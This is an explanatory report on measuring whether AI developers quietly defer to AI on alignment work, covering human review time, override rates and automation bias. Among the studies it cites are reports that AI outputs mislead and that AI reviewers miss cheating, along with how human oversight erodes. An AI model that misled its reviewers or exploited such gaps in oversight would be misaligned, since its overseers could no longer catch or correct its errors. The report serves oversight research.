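# Indicators that an AI developer is already deferring to AI on alignment

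## What is unacknowledged deference to AI, and why measure it?

Unacknowledged deference to AI occurs when an AI developer relies on its models' judgment about whether those models are safe, though no one there decided that it should. This can happen through habit, or because of the speed or volume of the work. For example, a reviewer skims a report she would once have read, the model's verdict goes into a release document, and the next verdict is included more easily. The subject is part of alignment, the work of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals and respect the limits that its developers intend.

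Alignment concerns what a system is trying to do, and an aligned system need not be clever or good. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* gives the examples of an aligned AI too stupid to finish its task and one that faithfully runs a phishing campaign for a scammer.

### What alignment work consists of

Most alignment work at an AI developer looks like other technical work. Researchers write evaluations, which test how a model behaves in chosen situations. They also run experiments on training methods and watch training runs for signs of trouble. Eventually somebody has to decide whether to release the model. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) calls the basis for that decision an "overall safety assessment", which estimates how likely it is that the next model is not covertly pursuing aims of its own. The assessment may be a long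 formal document or one person's opinion.

Some of this is easy to check, such as whether code runs. The assessment itself is harder to check, because nobody can put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and wait to see what happens. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, readings of the model's internal activity and trials on weaker models, and then judge how much the results prove. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that human judgment on questions of this kind is systematically flawed. Work on making models more capable is easier to check, because researchers can train a model, score it on a benchmark, adjust and try again.

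AI systems already do a good deal of alignment work. According to Transformer, current models can write the code for an experiment, run it and plot the results, and Anthropic has built "auditing" agents that design tests and investigate new models, though these agents have many limitations. At this early stage, people still set the direction and put the safety assessment together. But even work that looks mechanical involves many small decisions. An agent that probes a new model for bad behaviour chooses which behaviours to look for, how to construct the scenario, how to interpret the results and what to report. In the later stage that Bowkis and colleagues sketch, agents invent the metrics and increasingly write the assessment too, while people act rather like a funding body reading its grant holders' reports.

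### Using, delegating and deferring

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model deceives users. A researcher designs several hundred test conversations, reads the transcripts and forms a view. She then has an AI system write the code that counts and plots the results. She is using AI rather than deferring to it, because if the code is wrong, the plot will probably conflict with what she has read.

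Next time, the researcher delegates the whole analysis to an AI system, which writes the conversations, grades them and drafts a report. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines good delegation as allocating tasks together with authority, responsibility and accountability, with clear roles and boundaries. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI agents, adds that every delegation should be explicit and reversible, and that the team should keep a register of what it has delegated and why. If she delegates on terms like these, the researcher still regrades a sample of the transcripts. She knows what would make her reject the report and has set aside time to check for it.

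Then, in a busy month, the AI reports "no sign of deception", and its report goes into the release file without anyone opening the transcripts. The developer is now deferring to the AI, because no one is in a position to notice a mistake in the report. The task and the AI haven't changed, and the register may still list the researcher as the reviewer.

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025), a philosophy paper, draws a related distinction between letting an AI's output replace one's own reasons and weighing it as one reason among others. A serious argument for replacement is that if an authority reliably outperforms you, mixing in your own evidence will tend to make you less accurate. Lange nonetheless favours weighing, and advises against deferring when, for instance, the question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved reliable. Alignment research looks like such a case.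 When Transformer asked alignment researchers how they check that a model is ready to do this research, they knew of no public benchmark and no agreement on what "good enough" would mean.

But the distinction is an awkward basis for measurement because it depends on what someone is thinking. A manager may sincerely believe that she weighed the report against her own view, when that view came from the report's summary.

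### A working test

Some writers use "deference" for something much larger. In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses it to mean that AIs do virtually all the work of developing more capable and aligned successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. Under full deference, people trust the AI with everything and would be in trouble if it turned out to be seeking power. Greenblatt allows for degrees, and expects deference on particular tasks to matter well before full deference arrives. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith uses "hand-off" for the point at which people no longer play a meaningful role in ensuring the safety or quality of automated alignment research. On Carlsmith's account, automating the research does not by itself amount to hand-off, since people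 could evaluate the work as it appears and step in only when they find a problem.

Both definitions describe an end state. A narrower test is more useful for detecting a developer that is moving toward it. For each question the AI answers, the test is **whether a person would have noticed a wrong answer before the decision took effect**. If not, the developer deferred on that question, regardless of its policies.

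Accepting an AI's report counts as deference if nobody would have caught an error in it, even if the report is correct. A person has to be able to notice the error in time, and a month after release is too late. A second AI that checks the first counts only if its warning reaches somebody who can act on it. A person is required because AI reviewers can miss problems. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that on very hard tasks AI outputs are often extremely misleading, that one AI's output can mislead another, and that AI reviewers are much more likely to miss cheating when nobody has told them to look for it.

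Carlsmith's watchers, who rarely intervene, pass the test if they would notice errors. In practice, people notice errors only with some probability. If they read half of the AI-written analyses and catch half of the wrong ones they read, three in four wrong analyses get through. The developer could still truthfully say that its staff review AI-written safety work.

### How deference could arrive without a decision

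In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck of AI development if people cannot review code as quickly as its Claude models write it. A company could then slow down to the pace of its reviewers or do less review. Hiring can help only to a limited extent, since only about 600 people worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI in 2025, according to an estimate in Transformer.

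Competition pushes developers to review less thoroughly. Rodriguez (2026) argues in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that no company wants to be first to slow down, because every week it holds back gives its rivals a chance to win customers, investors and researchers. She points out that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows the company to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. Greenblatt thinks avoiding deference becomes steadily less competitive, and less feasible, as AI systems improve.

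A developer can come to defer to AI without anyone deciding to stop checking its work. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies a method from safety engineering to a generic developer that uses AI coding agents internally, and describes how its controls could weaken over weeks and months. In this scenario, exceptions to the permission rules accumulate, and staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything. The number of proposed changes grows while the review requirements stay the same, so more changes compete for the same reviewers. Each adjustment is reasonable on its own, but they add up because the same pressures of productivity, trust and fatigue with false alarms push them all towards less control. This mechanism is plausible, but the analysis relied on public documents and did not confirm that the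 drift happens at any real company.

If the researcher with the deception reports has checked forty of them and found nothing wrong, she has a good reason to skim the forty-first, but she would have the same clean record if the reports contained errors of a kind she cannot see. Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect such errors. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that people catch and leaves the ones they miss. AI systems also make mistakes that a human colleague would probably not make, such as giving a test file a name that reveals the purpose of the test to the model being tested. The quantity of AI-written research also puts reviewers under pressure to hurry.

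Hardly any programmers read the machine code that a compiler (the program that translates source code into instructions for a processor) produces, so by the working test they defer to compilers every day. This is mostly harmless, because compiler bugs are rare, and when one matters the software usually misbehaves in a way that somebody can notice and repair. An over-optimistic safety assessment, however, may not be exposed until a dangerous model is released. Deference is therefore worth measuring even if the AI's judgment is good, because nobody could easily find out if it were bad.

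### The oversight gap

The most developed framework for such measurement comes from Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. People have oversight of AI research and development, in their sense, to the extent that they understand the process and exercise informed control over it. The framework has four parts:

- *Oversight demand* is how much oversight the process needs.
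- *Oversight capacity* is the ability to provide it, including expertise, staff hours and monitoring tools.
- *Oversight achieved* is how much actually takes place.
- The *oversight gap* is demand minus oversight achieved.

The subtraction deliberately leaves out a company's capacity to review. A company with skilled reviewers and good tools may still skip the review because of cost or negligence.

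Automation can narrow or widen the gap. It narrows the gap if AI systems take over routine coding and leave researchers more time to check, or if the systems make fewer errors than people do. AI agents also leave extensive logs, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human staff would not accept. But agents produce more experiments, code and decisions per day that need review. Companies may employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may no longer know their own systems well enough to recognise an error. Faster progress makes each decision more consequential and leaves less time for it. Chan and colleagues note that the hours automation frees may also go into making models more capable, which would increase the demand for oversight again.

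The gap has no natural unit. People disagree about how much oversight is worth the money and time it takes, so Chan and colleagues look at changes in demand for oversight rather than the absolute level of demand. Their framework might show that a gap is widening, but it can't show how wide the gap is.

The framework and the working test can also give different results. Chan and colleagues count automated oversight tools as a way to narrow the oversight gap, which is fair if the tools work well. But a developer that replaces its human reviewers with an excellent AI reviewer would narrow its gap and also defer more to AI. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how anyone knows that the AI reviewer is excellent.

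### Leading, lagging and proxy indicators

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics. Five come from experiments on AI systems, two from staff surveys, three from records of day-to-day research and four from facts about the organisation, such as headcount and spending. One of the most direct is the proportion of AI-written outputs that turn out to have defects, broken down by how much human review they received. They also consider it among the most laborious to collect.

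A *leading* indicator changes before the thing it is meant to warn of, and a *lagging* indicator changes afterwards. Scores on tests of AI research skill are leading because they rise before companies hand research over to AI, though nobody can translate them into a precise forecast. Many of the 14 metrics are lagging, such as defects that surface after release. Chan and colleagues concede that by the time the numbers look worrying, much of the opportunity to intervene may have passed.

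A *proxy* indicator stands in for something that nobody can measure directly, and it may change before or after that thing does. Lines of code are a poor proxy for productivity. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. Proxies become less reliable when people try to improve the proxy itself. For example, if a company set a target for minutes of review per change, some reviewers would leave the review window open without reading the change.

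Deference can be measured only by proxy, because the working test depends on what would have happened if an answer had been wrong. Five signs give indirect evidence of it.

| Sign | What it is meant to detect |
|---|---|
| Human review time for each AI-written change to code, data or training | Attention spread so thin that a reviewer could not find a mistake |
| Override rate: how often people correct, reject or reverse the AI | Reviewers who approve by default |
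| Whether staff can reconstruct, without AI help, the reasoning behind a safety decision | Approval by people who no longer understand what they are approving |
| Share of safety judgments that rest on a model's verdict | Decisions with no human check underneath the AI's answer |
| Unread share: how much AI-produced safety research no person has read in full | Findings that count as evidence although nobody was in a position to object to them |

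## How much human attention does each AI-written change get?

A person can notice a mistake in an AI-written change only if she looks at it for long enough. Nobody can observe her attention directly, but software development leaves records that approximate it fairly well. A programmer or an AI agent usually submits a change as a *pull request*, a set of proposed edits to shared code. Other people can comment on it, ask for revisions or approve it, and merging it adds the edits to the shared code. At an AI developer, that code includes training recipes, tests for deception and monitoring software, so a careless review can affect safety as well as the product.

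### The measures and how to compute them

The most direct measure is *review minutes per change*, which is the number of minutes people spent reviewing in a given period divided by the number of changes merged in that period. The count has to include changes that nobody reviewed. If a team spends 100 minutes reviewing ten changes and merges ten more without review, the average is five minutes per change. Leaving out the unreviewed changes would double it.

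Changes differ in size, so it also helps to divide review time by the number of lines changed. Suppose a reviewer spends forty minutes on a change of 200 lines, or 12 seconds a line. Her colleagues then start using AI agents and produce eight times as much code, but she still has only forty minutes. She now has 1.5 seconds for each of 1,600 lines. Reading them at her old pace would take five hours and twenty minutes.

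The average doesn't show how she spends the time. She might skim all 1,600 lines, or she might read 200 of them as carefully as before and never open the other 1,400. The second could be sensible if she knows which 200 lines matter. Line counts are also a crude measure of how much attention a change needs, since deleting 500 lines of dead code takes little thought, while a one-character edit to a training setting may need an afternoon of review.

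Chan and colleagues propose using time-tracking software to measure how researchers spend their time (number 8 of their 14 metrics). AI would sort what is on a researcher's screen into activities such as writing code, designing experiments, prompting an assistant and reviewing AI output. The company would then report the mean and median share of time that researchers spend on each. Chan and colleagues rate this as moderately feasible, though someone has to build the software and staff may object to the surveillance. The software would also miss thinking that happens away from the screen, and it can't detect whether someone looking at the screen is concentrating.

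The share of time that researchers spend reviewing AI-written changes can rise while the time spent on each change falls. A researcher who works 40 hours a week and spends 10% of that time reviewing 24 changes gives each one ten minutes. If a year later she spends 20% of her time reviewing 192 changes, each gets two and a half minutes. A company that published only the percentages would appear to have doubled its oversight.

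*Review coverage* is easier to compute, because code-hosting services record who reviewed each change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) counts a merged change as reviewed if at least one human account other than the author's formally reviewed it within eight weeks of its creation. This definition suits code written by people, but it can miscount human attention when agents write the code. If an engineer has an agent write code on her machine, reads every line and submits it under her own name, her reading doesn't count, because she is listed as the author. If the agent submits the same change from its own account, the change counts as reviewed even if she approves it without reading it.

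*Comments per thousand lines* is meant to measure how closely reviewers look at code. Bodkin and colleagues divide the number of comments reviewers leave on specific lines by the number of lines added or deleted, using only changes that a person reviewed. They count at most 20 comments per reviewer on any one change, so that a few long arguments don't dominate. The figure can fall even when reviewers look just as closely, because the code needs less criticism or because a reviewer who spots a problem tells an agent to fix it instead of leaving a comment.

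Another measure is *delay before approval*. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) separates the wait before the first human review from the time between that review and the merge. It excludes reviews by bots, which respond within seconds and would make the first wait look negligible. Delay is the hardest of these measures to interpret, because a change that took three days to approve may have spent nearly all of that time in a queue. A very short delay on a very large change is more informative, because nobody can read 2,000 lines in ninety seconds.

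### How much code AI writes at the large developers

Published figures from the large developers mostly concern the amount of code. Anthropic reports that as of May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from low single digits before February 2025. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose eightfold. OpenAI's Greg Brockman put the AI-written share there at 80% in a 2026 interview that Bodkin and colleagues cite. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that 75% of the company's new code was "AI-generated and approved by engineers" (Singh, *75% of all new code at Google is AI-generated, Sundar Pichai says*). The share had been 25% in 2024 and 50% in the autumn of 2025, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026).

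These percentages don't all count the same thing. Anthropic's figure is a share of lines merged to production, while its leaders' estimate of 90% or more also includes scripts and experimental code. In October 2025, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed reports that the company had already reached 90%. The measure may be going out of use. *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* (Fraga, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Pichai considered it no longer relevant and Google was tracking productivity and quality instead.

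Engineers can still review code carefully when AI writes a high share of it. The volume of code per engineer matters more, but even an eightfold rise doesn't mean that each line gets an eighth of the attention. An engineer who used to spend five hours a day writing code and one hour reviewing it could now spend all six on review. That would be six times the review hours for eight times the code, so each line would get three-quarters of the attention it used to get. We can't tell from the code figures whether Anthropic's engineers have used their time this way.

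Anthropic says that human code review has become a new bottleneck. This is partly reassuring, because a queue forms only where people still insist on reviewing changes before merging them. It would be more worrying if the bottleneck disappeared without the company hiring reviewers or slowing down. In July 2026 Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, published a scale of AI adoption and placed Anthropic on the third step. Bodkin and colleagues describe that step as one where the safeguards are automatic reviews and controls on the agents' inputs, and people step in only for exceptions.

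### Review in open-source AI projects

Outsiders can inspect the review records of public projects, though not those of OpenAI or Anthropic. Bodkin and colleagues collected pull requests from 224 organisations on GitHub, the largest code-hosting service. Their sample consists of 1,278 repositories (separate code collections) from 179 AI developers, and 857 repositories on AI topics from 45 broader organisations such as Google and Microsoft. The study uses the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, as a baseline for the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026. Each quarter has between 54,000 and 162,000 merged changes.

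Bodkin and colleagues looked for three traces of AI use:

- markers in the code's history, such as a line that credits Claude Code or names Cursor as co-author
- submissions from the accounts of known coding agents
- the standard prefixes that some tools give to the branches (working copies of the code) they create.

None of the submitted changes examined from early 2024 showed traces of AI tools, but 17% of those from the second quarter of 2026 did. The true share must be higher, because some tools leave no mark by default and a common way of tidying up the history before a merge erases the marks that others leave.

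They then divided the changes into three groups: those with detected AI use, those without it, and all changes from 42 accounts that merged at least 300 changes in one of the quarters. Bodkin and colleagues call these accounts "fleet operators" because they appear to use automation to submit changes in bulk, but the study defines them by volume alone and draws no conclusion about whether AI wrote the code. The last two rows of the table come from dividing the study's monthly line counts by its counts of reviewed changes.

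| | No detected AI use | Detected AI use | Very high-volume accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review coverage, early 2024 | 77–78% | none detected | 44–55% |
| Review coverage, June 2026 | 79% | 71% | 20% |
| The same, weighted by contributor | 78% | 78% | 44% |
| Comments per thousand lines, early 2024 | 4.0 | none detected | 1.4–2.2 |
| Comments per thousand lines, June 2026 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Lines per reviewed change, early 2024 | 366 | none detected | 228 |
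| Lines per reviewed change, June 2026 | 603 | 772 | 732 |

Coverage stayed near 80% for ordinary changes but fell below 30% for those from the high-volume accounts, whose share of merged changes grew from about 5% to 15%. By June 2026, comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of the early-2024 level on changes with detected AI use and to 46% on changes without it. Meanwhile, the median regular contributor was submitting 2.8 times as much code per quarter.

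Reviewers still took part about as often, but they wrote much less per line of code. This is only weak evidence that AI-written code is getting through review unread.

Reviewers also commented less on changes with no detected AI use. Undetected AI use probably explains some of this decline, since many of the "other" changes in 2026 must have had AI help. But the study has only one baseline quarter, followed by a gap of a year and a half, so the numbers would look the same if reviewers had already been commenting less for some unrelated reason.

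Much of the drop also comes from the size of the changes. In early 2024 a reviewed change had about 366 lines and drew about 1.45 comments. In June 2026 a change without detected AI use had 603 lines and drew 1.10 comments, and one with detected AI use had 772 lines and drew 1.11. Comments per change fell by about a quarter, and longer changes account for the rest of the drop. People seem to have been reviewing more but falling behind. Reviewers outside the high-volume accounts wrote roughly twice as many comments in June 2026 as in an average month of early 2024, on nearly five times as many lines, though the sample also had more active repositories by then.

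How much this matters depends on what the extra lines are. Bodkin and colleagues include generated files in their line counts, and no one normally reads those. If generated files make up most of the growth, reviewers were right to ignore them. If the extra lines are ordinary code, the projects have the same problem as the reviewer with forty minutes to read 1,600 lines.

The coverage gap between AI-written and other changes is even weaker. The pooled figures count every change equally, so a few very busy repositories with loose review habits can pull the average down. Weighting each repository by its number of core contributors removes the gap, with both groups at 78% in June 2026. The typical contributor works on a project that reviews AI-written changes as often as any others. Similarly, most of the fall to 20% in human review of high-volume accounts' changes comes from repositories that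 joined the sample later or were active only intermittently. Among the 332 repositories active in all four quarters, people reviewed 44% of these accounts' changes in June 2026, compared with 44–55% in early 2024.

These are also public projects. A frontier developer's private repositories have different staff, deadlines and review rules, and probably a larger share of AI-written code, so review there could be better or worse. Bodkin and colleagues treat the review figures as cues for where to look more closely, for instance with a comprehension audit, and warn that stable figures would not prove that anyone understood the code.

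### A company that doubled its output

Unlike the open-source study, the study by He and colleagues used a firm's internal records. The firm, an unnamed, mid-sized software company, gave its engineers AI coding tools without spending limits. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged changes per engineer within twelve months. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

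The company hit its target in the tenth month. Changes per active developer rose from an average of 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The median change also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so developers hadn't simply cut the same work into smaller pieces. By the end, about 90% of changes carried the company's label for AI-written code.

The total volume of changes rose 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing rose 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer about doubled. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. He and colleagues also separate human reviews that include a written comment from silent approvals. The share of changes that received a review with a comment fell from 39% to 21%, while the share that received only a silent approval stayed at around half.

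This is better evidence of declining attention than the open-source comment rate, because it counts changes rather than lines and longer files can't distort it in the same way. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month both before and after the rise, while the number of silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. Each reviewer seems to have had a roughly fixed capacity for careful review and to have approved nearly everything beyond it without much scrutiny.

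During 2025, the slowest tenth of changes took longer and longer to get from first commit (the first saved piece of work) to merge. The threshold for that tenth peaked at about 66 hours, then fell because the company let more changes bypass careful human review, including through an automatic approval route that it introduced late in the period. For changes that received a human comment, the same threshold was still around 73 hours in 2026, higher than before the rise. People stopped reviewing a third of the code at about the time the overall delay fell, so a falling average delay does not show that a developer has solved its review problem.

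Little seems to have broken as human attention fell. The share of changes that reversed an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and it is the best evidence in either study that the lost attention did little harm. However, they note that counting reversals misses many defects, as well as code that has become harder to maintain.

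Engineers reverse a change when they notice that something has gone wrong, and problems in safety work can be harder to spot. Somebody will notice within the hour if a change to the checkout page stops customers from paying. But if a change makes a deception test slightly too easy to pass, the model gets a better score, which people are likely to take as good news.

### Could better code and automated review justify less human time?

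One objection is that people should spend less time per line if the code is better and a machine has already checked it, just as a reviewer should give a routine edit by an excellent colleague less scrutiny than a beginner's first attempt.

In late 2025, many staff at Anthropic thought Claude's code was worse than the human-written code there. By mid-2026 they judged the two about equal, and the company expected Claude's to be better within a year. These are opinions, though they come from people who work with the code every day. Anthropic also uses an automated Claude reviewer to check proposed changes before they merge. When the company ran this tool on its past code, it found that reviewing every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site.

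Even if AI-written code has fewer defects per line, more defects can get through when there is much more code. Suppose that people write code with ten defects per thousand lines and reviewers catch half, so five get through. An AI system then writes code with only five defects per thousand lines, and the company drops human review. Five per thousand still get through, but if the company now merges 8,000 lines for every 1,000 it used to merge, that makes 40 defects where there were five. An automated reviewer that catches a third of them leaves about 27. To get back to five with that reviewer in place, the AI would have to make fewer than one defect per thousand lines, about a tenth of the human rate, so code that is only "roughly level" with human code would fall far short.

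Accepting more bugs in exchange for more code may still be worthwhile for an ordinary product, since the extra code is useful and the company can fix the extra bugs. It is less attractive where a single serious defect could let a dangerous model through, because the total number of defects then matters more than the defect rate.

The bugs in Anthropic's analysis had already got past the company's engineers, so catching a third of them means that the tool adds something to what people do. The analysis doesn't measure how many of the bugs that people normally catch the tool would miss, which one would want to know before removing human reviewers. It also leaves out flaws that never caused a visible incident, which are the ones to worry about in a safety test.

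When Claude reviews code written by Claude, the reviewer may share the misunderstanding that caused a bug. Two engineers who trained at different places tend to have different blind spots. Even a different model may not help unless someone has told it what to look for, as Redwood Research observed of AI reviewers and cheating. Bodkin and colleagues accept AI review as a useful control, but not as a substitute for human understanding while nobody has shown that it is adequate. They also cite older research on open-source software by McIntosh and colleagues, which found that participation in code review predicted the number of defects after release.

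A developer could settle much of this by comparing defect rates at different levels of human review, as Chan and colleagues propose. The most informative test would be to have people review a random sample of changes that the automated reviewer had already passed, at the old, slow pace. If they found no serious defect in 300 changes, the developer could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%, because at a rate of 1% there would be only a 5% chance of finding none. At forty minutes each, the reviews would take 200 hours, or five weeks of one engineer's time. The result would cover only defects that a careful person can find, so it would depend on the reviewers' catch rate, but it would be far better evidence than a falling number of comments or a flat number of reversals.

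The objection is therefore partly right, because a developer that has done this kind of sampling may have good grounds for spending less human time per line. It is still deference by the working test, since no person would notice a mistake in the changes that people skip. But the developer can make that deference deliberate. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review, decide in advance which changes may go in without human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer look at. An AI developer could keep a list of this kind, with deception tests, monitoring software and training recipes marked as code that a person must read. A fall in review minutes on the rest of the codebase would then be what the policy intended, while a fall on the marked files would mean that people were departing from it.

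## What does it mean when people overrule the AI less often?

The *override rate* is the share of AI outputs that a person corrects, rejects or reverses. A developer can track it to see whether reviewers find anything wrong with the AI's work, since review records show only how long they spent on it. If staff never overrule the AI, their reviews change nothing. But staff also have little to overrule if the AI is nearly always right, so a falling rate can mean that the AI is improving or that staff are deferring to it more.

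### What to count

The usual measure for coding agents is the number of interventions per session, meaning the times someone corrects the agent, redirects it or takes over. A company can also count the proposed changes, plans or commands that people reject, and those they accept but later undo. An engineer might revert a merged change, for example, or, much more rarely, people might reverse a release decision after accepting a model's recommendation.

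The override rate depends heavily on when the company measures it. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research by Sabouri and colleagues, who found that developers readily accept AI suggestions at first but eventually keep only 52% of them. A company that counted only immediate rejections would report a low override rate, but the rate would be 48% if it counted all the suggestions developers didn't keep.

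People often intervene for reasons other than correcting the AI. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code by cause. In the largest group, 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone, and in 5% the user had changed the requirements. A raw count of interruptions is therefore a rough measure of how many mistakes people catch.

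### Why a falling rate is ambiguous

Three quantities determine the override rate. Let *e* be the share of AI outputs that are wrong, *d* the catch rate (the share of wrong outputs that reviewers notice) and *f* the rate at which reviewers overrule outputs that were right. Then:

**override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f**

The first term covers justified overrides and the second covers mistaken ones. Wrong outputs that nobody notices matter most for safety. They make up e × (1 − d) of all outputs, and the override rate does not count them.

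Suppose an AI system analyses the results of safety tests, and 10% of its analyses are wrong. Reviewers catch 80% of the wrong ones and never overrule a right one (so *f* is zero), which makes the override rate 8%. A year later the rate is 2%. The table gives three ways this could have happened.

| | Share wrong (*e*) | Catch rate (*d*) | Override rate | Wrong and unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
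| Starting point | 10% | 80% | 8% | 2% |
| The AI makes fewer mistakes | 2.5% | 80% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Reviewers notice fewer mistakes | 10% | 20% | 2% | 8% |
| Both | 4% | 50% | 2% | 2% |

If the AI improved and the reviewers stayed as careful as before, 0.5% of analyses contain errors that nobody catches. If the AI stayed the same and the reviewers stopped noticing its mistakes, the figure is 8%, 16 times as high. A manager who sees only the override rate can't tell which of these happened. In the mixed case, the AI makes 60% fewer mistakes, but as many go uncaught as at the start because the reviewers became less careful as it improved.

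The override rate can also fall because reviewers make fewer mistaken overrides. If the reviewers had also been overruling 5% of the correct analyses at the start, the override rate would have been 12.5%. If they learned to stop doing that, the rate would drop to 8% with no loss of safety, and everyone would save time.

A rising override rate isn't always good news either. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code with the help of AI-written reviews. The AI reviews changed what the developers paid attention to, and they found more minor problems but no more of the serious ones. Their override rate would have risen while their catch rate for serious errors stayed the same. It makes sense to compute the override rate separately for errors that could change a safety decision, even though there will be far fewer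 of them.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have reported

Anthropic reports that its staff intervened in a Claude Code session 5.4 times on average in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, a fall of 39%. Over the same months, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Claude itself sorted the sessions by difficulty and determined which had succeeded.

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that for a year its staff had been correcting, redirecting or taking over from Claude steadily less often, including on the most open-ended problems. Claude's success rate on those problems had reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic treats the decline in corrections as evidence that Claude writes code that works.

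The two trends aren't independent, though they seem to support each other. In the June figures, a Claude judge decides whether a session succeeded, and one condition is that the agent needed no corrections. If an engineer overlooks a flaw, she doesn't correct it, and the session counts as a success unless the judge spots the flaw. If engineers became less careful, corrections would therefore fall and the success rate would rise, even if Claude had not improved.

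Claude has clearly improved. Anthropic cites measurements by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete half the time. In March 2024 Claude Opus 3 managed software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and two years later Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks that take 12 hours. These scores don't depend on whether anyone corrects the model, so some of the fall in interventions probably reflects fewer mistakes. We still don't know what share of Claude's remaining mistakes the staff notice.

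Data on Claude Code's wider user base are somewhat reassuring. New users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupt more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and it counts against the idea that experienced users simply stop paying attention. However, Anthropic acknowledges that they may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. People also interrupt an agent when they can see that something is wrong, so the interruption rate doesn't measure the flaws they can't see.

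OpenAI's researchers still intervene often on long tasks. The company's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention, so somebody was evidently following the work. Here too, an AI classifier judged success, and OpenAI left out the tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Those may well include much of the research in which mistakes are hardest to see. An intervention also shows only that someone caught one problem, and there may have been others that nobody caught.

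### How well people check a machine that is usually right

Psychologists were in effect studying the catch rate long before coding agents existed. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine's cues instead of looking for information and thinking it through. This bias leads people to make commission errors, in which they follow a wrong instruction from the machine, and omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. A researcher who overlooks deception in a set of transcripts because the AI's report lists none has made an omission error.

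*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes one such experiment. Eighty students flew simulated flights in which they had to respond to 100 events on their gauges and map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses, but it failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, so they caught about 35% of them.

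The experimenters had told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always accurate. On average, the students thought the aid's instructions were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Knowing that a system makes mistakes evidently isn't enough to make people check it. The students with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84 for those without it, but the aid made them much worse at handling the cases in which it failed.

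Putting a reviewer's name on an approval form is a weak remedy for this. Mosier and colleagues ran simulated flights with students and with commercial pilots, and in both groups the people who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. But in a study of pilots that Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published in 1998, accountability imposed by the experimenters made no significant difference. Only the pilots who reported an internal sense of accountability did better, and they may have been more careful to begin with.

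Adding a colleague doesn't clearly help either. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews missed problems and followed wrong instructions as often as people working alone. Training people about automation bias led them to follow wrong instructions less often, but they still missed problems as often as before.

These are old experiments with flight simulators, but people seem to treat AI systems in much the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions, some of them wrong. They were less likely to fix a wrong suggestion from an AI system if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI.

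Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, ran a similar experiment with a coding agent. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each completed six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a flaw that passed the automatic checks, and the instructions had warned that those checks covered only basic functionality. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 flaws (39%). In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five.

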